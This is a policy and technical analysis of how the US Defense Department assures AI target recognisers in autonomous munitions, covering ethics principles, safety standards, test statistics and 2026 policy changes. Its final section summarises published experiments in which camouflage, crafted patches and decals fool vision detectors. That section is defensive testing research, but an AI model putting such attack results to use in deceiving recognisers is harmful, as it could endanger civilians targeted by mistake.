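- **Reliable:** The AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and tests cover its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** The AI does its intended job, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave.

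The "equitable" principle is relevant to weapons because bias can be an ordinary technical fault. If few of the recogniser's training pictures showed buses from the country where the Army was fighting, it would probably misclassify those buses as tanks more often than other buses.

The senior officials check for plans to follow the principles before formal development, and check before fielding that use of the AI "will be consistent" with them. The second criterion also concerns the future, so a program could perhaps meet it with a credible commitment instead of a test result. Exempt weapons, including the example munition with only mode A, must follow the principles too, but no senior official has to check that they do.

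### The pathway and the toolkit

Both criteria also require consistency with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary Hicks signed in June 2022. The pathway divides the work of applying the principles into 64 lines of effort and makes offices across the department responsible for them. It is an awkward condition of approval because it is largely a plan for the department rather than a specification for a weapon.

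The main product for programs is a toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) announced it as a "voluntary process". According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the toolkit combines a questionnaire with a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source.

A team working on the example munition would start with a "statement of concern", such as the risk that the recogniser marks buses as armoured vehicles. It would then decide how to measure the problem, try to reduce it, test the result, record the evidence and watch for the problem after fielding. The toolkit labels some questions as gates, which a team should address before moving to the next stage, but each project chooses its own thresholds for passing them.

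The table separates what the directive requires from what the toolkit only recommends.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Plans for following the principles | Required for senior review |
| Tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" | Required for every weapon with AI |
| Tests that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data | Required for every weapon with AI |
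| Data sources that the relevant staff can audit | Required for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, as appropriate to the consequences of a failure |
| Statements of concern | Recommended |
| Data, model and system cards, which are short records describing each of these | Recommended |
| A record of who collected, labelled and altered the training data | Recommended |
| A matrix linking each version of the model to its test results | Recommended |

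CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* says the toolkit has no legal or policy authority, but suggests programs could use it to show the plans the directive requires. The same page lists a package of supporting documents for the directive's reviews as "in development". Without a standard package, the officials could receive a detailed record from one program and a few paragraphs of assurances from another.

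### "Reliable" and "governable" as test requirements

Neither principle contains a number, so a program has to set its own. The requirements below are examples for mode B, in which the munition chooses its own targets. The last column covers whether work under MIL-STD-882E and its software guide would already provide the evidence.

| Part of the principle | Possible requirement | Evidence from safety work |
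|---|---|---|
| Reliable: well-defined uses | Mode B works only in open desert, by day and between 200 and 600 m above the ground | Partly. Hazard analysis considers the intended use and surroundings but need not produce limits like these |
| Reliable: safety | The recogniser marks no more than one in 500 civilian vehicles of each common type | Yes, if the program treats an attack on the wrong target as a mishap |
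| Reliable: effectiveness | It marks at least 90% of armoured vehicles | Mostly no. A missed tank is usually a failed mission, not an accident |
| Reliable: entire life cycle | Engineers repeat the tests after every retraining and add pictures from operations | Largely. The guide requires new analysis and tests after software changes |
| Governable: avoiding unintended consequences | The munition holds back in 99% of tests with scenes unlike its training pictures | Partly. The guide covers abnormal conditions and faults, but a confident wrong label may not register as a fault |
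| Governable: disengaging | An operator can stop a dive until three seconds before impact, and the munition ends its search if it loses contact | Only if the program chose these features as safeguards |

Testers also need to run enough trials to show that the system meets a requirement. To be 95% confident that the recogniser marks fewer than one in 500 buses, they would need about 1,500 independent trials with buses and no mistakes. They would need another 1,500 for farm lorries. Neither the principle nor the directive specifies a level of confidence, so testers could try the recogniser on 50 buses, find no mistakes and call it reliable.

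CDAO uses object detection to illustrate the "governable" principle. It recommends tools that estimate how uncertain a model is, or that detect inputs unlike its training data. In a snowstorm, such a tool could stop the munition from relying on a recogniser trained in the desert. It would help less with a bus that closely resembled the tanks in the training images, because the image would not seem unusual. CDAO accepts that these tools meet only part of the principle.

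The wording on disengagement could mean that someone must be able to call off a single munition in flight, or only that the Army must be able to ground the rest after one has attacked a bus. Under the stricter reading, mode B without an abort button would fail the principle, and the officials could not approve it. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that no operator can override, and its drafters are unlikely to have ruled those out indirectly through a list of principles. The looser reading is more likely, and it adds much less protection for the people on the bus.

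### New evidence and familiar evidence

The most useful addition is a history of the training data. No task in MIL-STD-882E specifically calls for a history of the pictures used to train the recogniser. CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment*, the toolkit's questionnaire, asks how a team collected and labelled its data, whether some groups are missing and whether the data is out of date. The answers could show engineers which vehicles need extra tests before anyone launches the weapon.

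If the program kept the recommended matrix of model versions up to date and the reviewers checked it, the matrix could also show whether the lawyers, safety engineers and senior officials had all examined the same recogniser. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* also covers contracts, including whether the buyer and supplier have agreed who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong.

The assessment also considers which kind of error matters more. Engineers can often make a recogniser more cautious so that it mistakes fewer buses for tanks, but it will then miss more tanks. A safety analysis focuses on the misidentified buses and a performance target on the missed tanks, so a program needs to decide openly how to balance the two. The assessment also covers whether AI achieves something that a simpler tool could not, which MIL-STD-882E does not require a program to justify.

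Much of the rest repeats existing work. The "responsible" principle overlaps with the signatures for accepted risk, and most of the safety testing under "reliable" should happen under MIL-STD-882E anyway. In conference slides, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI listed a mapping to MIL-STD-882E among the toolkit's additional features (Johnson, 2025). The mapping could save a program from doing the same analysis twice, but it would not make the toolkit's new questions mandatory.

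### Who writes the testable requirements

Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not involve AI. The under secretary and the AI office must work out together the requirements for the AI principles and the pathway. The AI office must also issue guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

The public toolkit does not contain a finished set of such requirements. CDAO leaves performance measures and thresholds to individual projects and promises benchmarks for common military uses in future versions. The two offices may have written firmer requirements for internal use or published them separately. If they have not, a central part of the 2023 directive is still missing, because the program and the approvers are left to agree on what "consistent with the principles" means.

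The division has largely disappeared. The AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved it into the research office, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026). Some analysts warned that this could sideline the department's AI work, but Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, argued that it let the office move much faster. One under secretary can now settle disagreements about the requirements, so there is less excuse for leaving them unfinished. But the AI office is now less independent of that under secretary, an official who approves weapons before formal development.

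### The January 2026 instruction

In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a different emphasis (Department of War, 2026). The department must use models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In the same passage, he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers and told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

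The contract clause limits what suppliers can forbid, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but does not change what the department must check. It could still weaken the "reliable" principle in practice. A supplier that had tested a recogniser only in deserts might want its contract to prohibit use in towns. Under the new language, the supplier could presumably still warn the Army about the lack of testing, but the Army would have to set that limit itself.

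Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His memorandum lists policies on testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research office and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The AI principles, the directive and MIL-STD-882E are all policy, so on a literal reading the board might be able to waive parts of them.

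The memorandum does not mention senior review, and the directive reserves waivers of that review for the deputy secretary, so the board's powers can be read more narrowly. Even so, the same under secretary oversees the requirements for AI, approves weapons before formal development and runs the board for removing obstacles. A program that found the AI conditions inconvenient could ask that official for relief from them.

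The memorandum does not repeal the 2020 principles, though Defense One (2026) fairly described the new strategy's tone when it listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the things the strategy sweeps aside. The technical side of "equitable" also still applies, since the passage on ideological tuning does not prevent engineers from correcting a recogniser that is worse at identifying local buses.

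### The assurance rules in NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which ordered the revision of the directive, requires national security AI to have four qualities. Two of them, reliability and controllability, resemble the Pentagon's 2020 principles that AI be "reliable" and "governable". A third, robustness, goes further than the 2020 principles. A robust system must maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the "reliable" principle calls for testing only within defined uses.

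A robustness test of the example munition might include forests even if the Army planned to use mode B only in deserts. No recogniser will work equally well everywhere, so it would be sensible to require it to hold back when its performance falls. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, seems better suited to a general-purpose model than to a recogniser with one task. The memorandum has no direct counterpart to "traceable", the principle that adds most to the safety standard.

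The memorandum also ordered a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance and standard methods for testing national security AI, both due by 3 October. These could supply some of the detail that the principles lack. White House officials review both before publication, and the test methods may be classified, so outsiders might never learn what level of performance they require. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, which would give suppliers a stronger reason to meet them than they have to fill in a voluntary questionnaire.

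The administration presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster without giving up control. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single suppliers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises responsible use and clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That criticism matters more for surveillance than for a munition that seeks out tanks. For weapons, the larger concern is that the memorandum requires both reliable AI and fast deployment without explaining which takes priority when a test takes too long.

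### Whether the principles still apply

The 2020 principles and the 2022 pathway appear to remain in force. NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance", but the principles and the pathway are older than that memorandum and came from the Pentagon. No known public order withdraws either. CDAO's *Responsible AI* still links to both and states that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the principles.

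Another page from the office refers to the "DoW AI Ethical Principles". The department began using its new name, the Department of War, in September 2025, so someone must have edited that wording since then and kept the principles, whereas an old page could have been overlooked. The toolkit's home page now calls it the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence" toolkit, although its inner pages still use "Responsible". The office has given no public reason for the change.

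Enforcement is harder to judge. The Pentagon has never published a senior review, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official has ever questioned a program's data records or rejected its plans for meeting the AI principles. The overdue revision of the directive could replace the five principles with the four qualities in NSPM-11. Programs would then face a broader demand for robustness but could lose the requirement for auditable data sources, unless the new text kept it elsewhere.

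## What does software rigor leave unproved about machine learning?

A program can complete every task at MIL-STD-882E's most demanding level of rigor without establishing how often its recogniser will mistake a bus for a tank. The tasks can show a lot about the software around the recogniser, including whether the example munition will stay inside its square. But the recogniser's behaviour depends on its learned numbers, called weights. Engineers have to test the recogniser to find out what it will do, and they need a very large number of trials to rule out rare mistakes.

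### The analysis tasks

In mode B, where the munition chooses its own targets, index 1 requires analysis of the recogniser's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth testing.

Some of the munition's requirements are easy to state completely. For example, it must never dive at a target outside its 5 km square, and every point on the map is either inside or outside that square. The requirement to recognise an armoured vehicle is harder to state completely. A list of enemy models would settle which vehicles count, but not which camera images show one, because a tank may be under a tarpaulin, half behind a wall or burnt out. Engineers use machine learning for this task because nobody knows how to write the rule.

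For a recogniser, analysts have labelled pictures instead of a rule. They can check whether the labels are right and whether the collection includes local buses, dusk and dust, but they cannot show that it covers everything the munition will meet. The problem extends beyond recognisers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

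Analysis of the architecture is the part of software rigor that works best for machine learning. Engineers can arrange the software so that the recogniser only proposes a target, and a small conventional program checks the target's position, the time since launch and any abort command before allowing a dive. If that program is the only route to the flight controls and the navigation is accurate, analysts can show that no mistake by the recogniser will send the munition after a target outside the square. However, if the recogniser mistook a bus inside the square for a target, the bus would pass the same checks.

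Analysing the design can show that a recogniser will fail at a task, but not that it will succeed. Suppose that, from a certain height, the camera's picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 500 m of ground. Each pixel covers half a metre, so a 7 m tank is 14 pixels long and a 1 m red cross on an armoured ambulance is only two pixels wide. Analysts could conclude from these figures that the recogniser will not reliably detect the cross from that height. If the munition flew low enough for the cross to fill 20 pixels, the recogniser might still miss it, because the design does not determine what the weights respond to.

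The code that runs a trained network is usually short and repetitive. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Reviewers can check that it does the arithmetic correctly, finishes in time and handles damaged images. But they learn almost nothing from one common measure of thorough testing, the share of the code that the tests have run, because a single picture can run nearly all of it. Reviewers should also look for unintended functions, such as a tendency in the recogniser to mark any long vehicle on sand, but no line of code would reveal that tendency.

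An acquisition program that has done this analysis does not have to record the high risk that applies by default when the analysis is skipped. This is justified for ordinary software, because the reviewers have read the logic that decides what the weapon does. Reviewers of a recogniser have read only the arithmetic, so the program avoids recording the high risk even though they know much less about how the weapon's decisions are made.

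### How many trials are enough?

Safety testing is the only index 1 task that directly examines how the trained recogniser behaves. With ordinary software, testers can often try a few typical values and the extremes, then reasonably assume that the values in between behave alike. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explain that this assumption is unsafe with AI because small and sometimes undetectable changes to an input can alter the output. Testers therefore have to rely more on statistics.

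If the munition attacks a wrong target on a fraction p of its flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to about 5% once n × p reaches 3. So after n flights without a wrong attack, testers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

The table applies this to 30-minute flights. The last column uses the example probabilities in MIL-STD-882E for an accident that kills someone.

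| Rate to rule out | Clean flights needed | Flying time | Risk level the result could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.5 million hours | Medium |

One munition flying nonstop would need 171 years to complete the flights in the last row. Fifty flights without a wrong attack would show only that the rate of wrong attacks is probably below 6%. A munition that attacked a wrong target once in every 100 flights would have a 61% chance of passing that test. A single wrong attack during testing would raise the total number of flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700.

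Testers can do much of this work on the ground by showing the recogniser stored pictures. A recogniser is easier to measure than most software, because anyone can count its mistakes on a given set of pictures. It is much harder to know whether its error rate will be the same in a war.

### Trials from the wrong conditions

A test without failures provides little evidence about conditions it did not include. Suppose the munition never attacks a wrong target in clear air but does so on one in 20 flights in dust. The Army tests it on 3,000 flights in clear air, sees no wrong attacks and concludes that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one in 10 wartime flights takes place in dust, the real rate is 1 in 200, five times the supposed limit. A representative set of 3,000 test flights would have included about 300 in dust and produced about 15 wrong attacks.

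The formula assumes that testers draw their trials from the same mix of conditions as real use, so more flights on clear days would not have helped. Nobody knows that mix before a war, and the enemy has some control over it.

The trials must also be independent. A video of one bus may contain 3,000 frames, but if the recogniser gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the others right, so the video is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Simulation can easily supply millions of different scenes, but a simulated street contains only what its designers thought to include.

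Test results also describe only the exact version that testers used. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that training on the same data more than once can produce different models. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware. If engineers compressed the recogniser after 3,000 clean trials to fit the munition's small computer, those trials would no longer be direct evidence about the weapon.

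### What the directive adds

Section 3 of the directive sets testing rules for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of its acquisition route or whether the Pentagon's testing offices oversee it. The rules therefore apply to the munition even if it has only mode A, where an operator picks each target.

Tests must be realistic and include enemies who adapt. This addresses the problem of testing under the wrong conditions more directly than the index 1 tasks do, although testers still have to guess which conditions matter. Tests of AI must also confirm that it is robust "according to design requirements". That is a weak test if the requirements are incomplete, because a recogniser can meet all of them and still fail in dust if they don't mention dust.

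The Department of Defense also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. For example, the recogniser might switch back and forth between two tanks, and the steering software might then aim at the bus between them, even if each part had passed its own tests. Analysts can look for such interactions but cannot show that they have found them all.

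The required tests of rapid reprogramming help limit how long a known fault lasts, but they do not show that a new version is better. Somebody also has to notice the fault before it can be corrected.

Monitoring after fielding could eventually provide the evidence that tests lack, because real operations supply the right conditions. But the example munition destroys itself when it attacks. Unless it transmits its pictures before impact, which it cannot do out of radio contact, engineers may never learn what it hit.

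### Does a state transition matrix fit a neural network?

A change in how a weapon moves between operating states can trigger a retest of the whole system. The directive calls the table of possible moves a "state transition matrix" and defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system".

A matrix suits the munition as a whole. If the munition's states are waiting, in transit to the area, searching, diving and shutting down, the matrix has 25 entries. Engineers can check that the munition never goes straight from transit to diving, or from shutting down to any other state.

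A state-transition matrix does not suit a simple image recogniser, which has no states to move between because it labels each picture independently. Engineers could treat each possible picture as a state, but even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, too many for anyone to fill in the matrix.

In the 25-entry matrix, everything the recogniser has learned affects only one entry, the move from searching to diving. The matrix shows that this move is possible, but not how often a bus would cause it. Testers could record that probability in the entry and treat a large change as a change to the matrix. A retrained recogniser that marked ten times as many lorries could then prompt a full retest. The directive's definition seems broad enough to allow this, but does not require it.

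### Attempts to adapt the standard

Safety officials have known about the gap since at least January 2021, when the Air Force's materiel command drafted a successor standard, MIL-STD-882F, with a cover letter calling the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". According to the letter, software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Nondeterminism is only part of the problem, because a trained recogniser with fixed weights can be deterministic and still mistake the same bus for a tank every time.

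The draft included AI in the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. According to Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, it also proposed an AI criticality matrix and index, but these were unfinished. Green, speaking in a personal capacity, found that MIL-STD-882E still contained no guidance on machine learning. In February 2021, a month after the draft, the Pentagon decided to set up the joint working group that later listed 62 gaps in the standard. The group includes the Pentagon's AI office, according to DeLuca and Vega. No new edition of the standard has appeared.

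The Navy tried a more detailed approach. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out 14 rigor tasks across five stages (requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing), with four to nine tasks used in each stage. According to Green, the confidence a program needs determines which tasks apply, and each task includes questions that help developers judge safety and reliability. The scheme keeps the structure of MIL-STD-882E but replaces questions about ordinary code with questions about learning. It should catch more mistakes in development, but trials are still needed to measure an error rate.

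The Army aviation safety office's 2024 risk assessment for AI software looks at a model's whole life, from collecting data to monitoring it in use. Mutuel identifies seven areas of concern:

- hazards in the data
- whether training requirements cover safety
- limits on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller
- the independence of training and testing models
- how comprehensive the validation is
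- whether engineers have properly implemented the limits on where and how the system operates
- whether reports from users lead to changes in the risk assessment

Pruning could matter a great deal for the example munition, because a smaller recogniser might do nearly as well overall but lose the ability to identify an uncommon type of bus. No task in MIL-STD-882E specifically addresses this.

More recent work has mostly concerned testing, not the safety standard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. The two guidebooks give programs more advice than they had in 2021, but the standard still has no finished AI index.

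The Pentagon may not want a new standard. At a September 2025 workshop reported by the Systems Engineering Research Center (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI described reading existing safety requirements "through an AI lens" rather than writing new ones. This avoids a long wait for a new standard, but "analyse the code" has no obvious equivalent for a model's weights, so two programs could apply the same requirement very differently.

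### Limits and independent safeguards

Engineers can reply that they need not prove the recogniser right if the rest of the munition keeps its mistakes from killing anyone. They handle many other unreliable parts this way, and the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends several methods that support this approach. Code isolation separates critical software from the rest. Runtime assurance typically uses a simpler, trusted program to monitor a complex one and take over when the complex one leaves safe limits. Engineers can then present an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Jin (2025) proposes a similar claims-based process for the Defense Department, meant to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

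This approach can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the munition also measures each target with a laser and rejects anything longer than 10 m, which would exclude a 12 m bus. Testers find that the recogniser wrongly marks fewer than one such bus in 1,000 as a target, and that the length check wrongly accepts fewer than one in 1,000. Each finding takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the two fail independently, the munition would attack fewer than one bus in a million. Testers would have shown this with 6,000 trials instead of about 3 million.

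The combined rate depends on the two checks failing independently, but dust could interfere with both the camera and the laser. If the length check accepted one in 10 of the buses that the recogniser misidentified, the combined rate could be as high as one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate with independent failures. To measure this, testers would need many buses that the recogniser misidentifies, and ordinary tests produce very few.

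They could look for such examples deliberately. The Systems Engineering Research Center recommends testing that searches for conditions in which a system fails, instead of only measuring its average performance. Such a search could supply hard cases for the length check, but not an error rate, because testers would have chosen the cases for being difficult. For the same reason, the 3/n formula would not apply to a search that found nothing.

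The case for safeguards is strongest for the limits on area and time, which engineers can write as explicit rules and check with the methods of MIL-STD-882E. If no civilians are in the square, the weapon cannot attack them, however bad its recogniser is. But the commander has to know that no civilians are there, which software analysis cannot establish. If the square contains a busy road, a minibus would pass the length check, and its passengers' safety would depend on the recogniser.

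### The test office's rules and staff

The Pentagon's operational testing office wrote the firmest rules for testing a recogniser. Its December 2024 manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data. Testers must withhold it from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the recogniser until it passed. The dataset must be representative of operations and include examples unlike the training data.

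The manual gives testers access to the training data and the model, and requires AI specialists on a program's test team. After fielding, testers must support timely detection of data drift, a change in the system's inputs. They must also support returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test methods for them are not mature enough. The manual covers the example recogniser because it learned from labelled pictures.

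These rules would prevent some of the worst mistakes, such as testing the recogniser on pictures it was trained on. But test organisations still have to define what counts as an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data matches the operational environment, but sets no minimum number of trials.

The office has had far fewer people to enforce its rules since the 2025 cuts, although its authorised civilian posts had recovered from 30 to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 20 of its posts were vacant even before the cuts. The land warfare area, which would probably handle an Army munition, went from 19 posts to five, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

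The cuts also removed people who worked on new technology. The office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directorate's head and the office's software and AI adviser had helped sponsor *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). The separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had only three of its 10 authorised posts filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

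Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, including some outside their expertise, which made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the programs it no longer oversaw had finished testing or been cancelled, so not all of the drop was lost oversight. GAO reported a risk and did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault.

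Secretary Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work that the law did not require, and estimated they would save $300 million a year. The services still have their own test agencies, and section 3 still applies to weapons that the office does not oversee. However, the directive makes the office responsible for directing data collection and some retesting after fielding. If nobody there has time to do this, parts of the monitoring rules may have little effect.

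Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees wrote that the department was not meeting this requirement. They also objected that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal later in August.

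## Can testing show that learned targeting resists deception?

Testing can show only that a recogniser resisted the decoys and disguises testers tried, not that it would resist others, which an enemy has good reason to look for. The directive requires weapons to withstand deception, but MIL-STD-882E and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules mostly deal with other problems.

### Errors, unfamiliar conditions and deception

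The example munition could attack a bus because of an ordinary error, unfamiliar conditions or a deliberate trick. Each calls for different tests.

| Problem | Example | What the error rate depends on | What tests can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The recogniser labels a clearly visible bus as a tank | How alike the two look to the camera | The rate, if the test pictures match real use |
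| Unfamiliar conditions | Snow, dust or a burnt-out lorry | Weather, terrain and battle damage | The rate in each condition that testers include |
| Deception | The enemy makes a bus look like a tank | What the enemy tries | Resistance to the disguises that testers include |

All three problems arise because engineers don't choose which features a recogniser uses. It learns whatever features separate tanks from other vehicles in the training pictures. If most of those tanks stood on sand, the recogniser might treat sand as a sign of a tank. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) call such cues "visual shortcuts" in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* and blame them for failures when lighting, weather or the visible part of an object changes. A simple recogniser also labels every picture, even one unlike anything in its training.

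Deception adds an opponent who searches for these weaknesses. The opponent can use decoys that imitate targets, camouflage that hides them, or crafted patterns computed to make a recogniser fail. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trace crafted patterns to work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Tom Brown and colleagues later introduced patches that work when placed in a scene.

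In mode A, an operator picks each target and might notice that a vehicle with a strange pattern on its roof is a bus, but a good dummy tank could fool both the operator and the recogniser. In mode B, the munition chooses its own targets and no person checks them.

### Three experiments

Public experiments mostly use general-purpose detectors, so they indicate what kinds of failure to expect in a weapon but not how often they would occur. Researchers usually report average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles, mislabels them or misjudges their location, so it is not the percentage of vehicles found.

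At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface more than its outline. Although nobody had designed the branches and nets to defeat this detector, its score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of the same kinds to 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

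Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were still plainly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart, which would matter for a munition that had to distinguish an enemy T-90 tank from an allied Leopard 2. The experiment did not test how much camouflage would help a vehicle hide from a camera several hundred metres above it.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, tested aerial views in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, but mostly on image files. They edited aerial photographs of New Zealand to hide cars from a known detector. Blending the cars into their surroundings lowered the detector's score from 98.3 to 18.3. Making them look instead like something common in that type of scene, such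 as trees, lowered it to 27.5.

The camouflage also worked on detectors that the team had not designed it to fool. YOLOv8's score, for example, fell from 95.4 to between 19 and 25. An enemy might therefore deceive a recogniser without having a copy of it. In a small physical test, the team projected camouflage onto 3D-printed cars and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but this is much weaker evidence than a trial with painted vehicles outdoors.

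*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found a much smaller effect from printed roof decals. In simulated aerial views, the crafted decal made four detectors lose at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than an ordinary decal of the same size did. Between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures also occurred with the ordinary decal, so an experiment without that comparison could attribute failures to the crafted pattern that any object on the roof would cause.

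The decals worked better against some models that label each pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes around objects. For one of these, the simulated effect was 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues recorded no successes when they put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, but this ruled out only a success rate above 13.3%, so the real effect might still have matched the simulation. If they used the usual 95% confidence, that limit corresponds to about 21 attempts.

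These experiments measured how well vehicles could avoid recognition. For the example munition, the most dangerous deception is the opposite, disguising a civilian vehicle such as a bus as a target. Testers would have to measure the two separately, because a recogniser that resists one might not resist the other.

### Distance, angle and light

Crafted patterns can work in the physical world under favourable conditions. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a test in which a detector gave a painted 1:24 model car an average score of 28, compared with 91 for the same car unpainted. The cameras were only 20 to 50 cm away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of a printed patch at distances of up to 9 m. The table combines these results with the simulated decal results for the model that lost the 12.1%.

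| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Printed patch in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* | The detector's score rose from 60 to 85 as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m |
| Height | Simulated decal by Shrestha and colleagues, seen from almost directly above | The model lost 69% of vehicles from 19–30 m up, but 4% from 50–63 m |
| Angle | The same simulated decal | The model lost 29% of vehicles within 10° of vertical, but none beyond 60° |
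| Light | Painted model car in *R-PGA* | The detector scored 18 in normal light, 30 in strong light and 36 in low light |

A pattern is less effective from higher up because the camera blurs its fine detail. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, as in the earlier calculation for the example munition, a pattern of 10 cm patches becomes a nearly even colour. Nets, dummy turrets and other large changes would remain much more visible, so they are probably the greater danger while the munition searches from several hundred metres up. Fine patterns could still matter late in a dive, when the target fills more of the picture.

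The effect of camouflage does not always decline with height. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), camouflage lowered detectors' scores by 19 to 30 points at every height tested between 12 and 30 m. However, those detectors scored only 22 to 44 without it, and a munition would normally search from much higher. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that most earlier designs worked much less well on a car's side than on its front, rear or roof.

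A detector can fail at an unusual angle even when the vehicle isn't disguised. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that, in simulation, a detector's score for an unpainted car fell from 97.6 to 45.3 as the camera rose from ground level to 60°. Testers who tried only disguised vehicles from that angle might blame the disguise for failures caused by the angle.

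Digital tests can also mislead testers about which trick works best. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips placed around a car lowered a detector's confidence more than a patch on the roof. In physical trials from 2022 that they cite, the roof patch generally worked better, perhaps because small errors in placing the strips spoiled their effect. Testers who used digital results to choose their field trials could leave out the more effective trick.

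### Defences

Engineers can train a detector to handle a disguise they know about. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of their training pictures. The detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones, but this recovered less than half of the drop that camouflage had caused. Just covering parts of the training pictures with black bars raised the score to 62.6, so training on partly hidden vehicles helped even when the pictures looked unrealistic.

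Training on one disguise can weaken performance against others. A version trained on more realistic multi-spectral covers did best against those covers, scoring 79.8, but scored only 64.9 on camouflaged vehicles overall.
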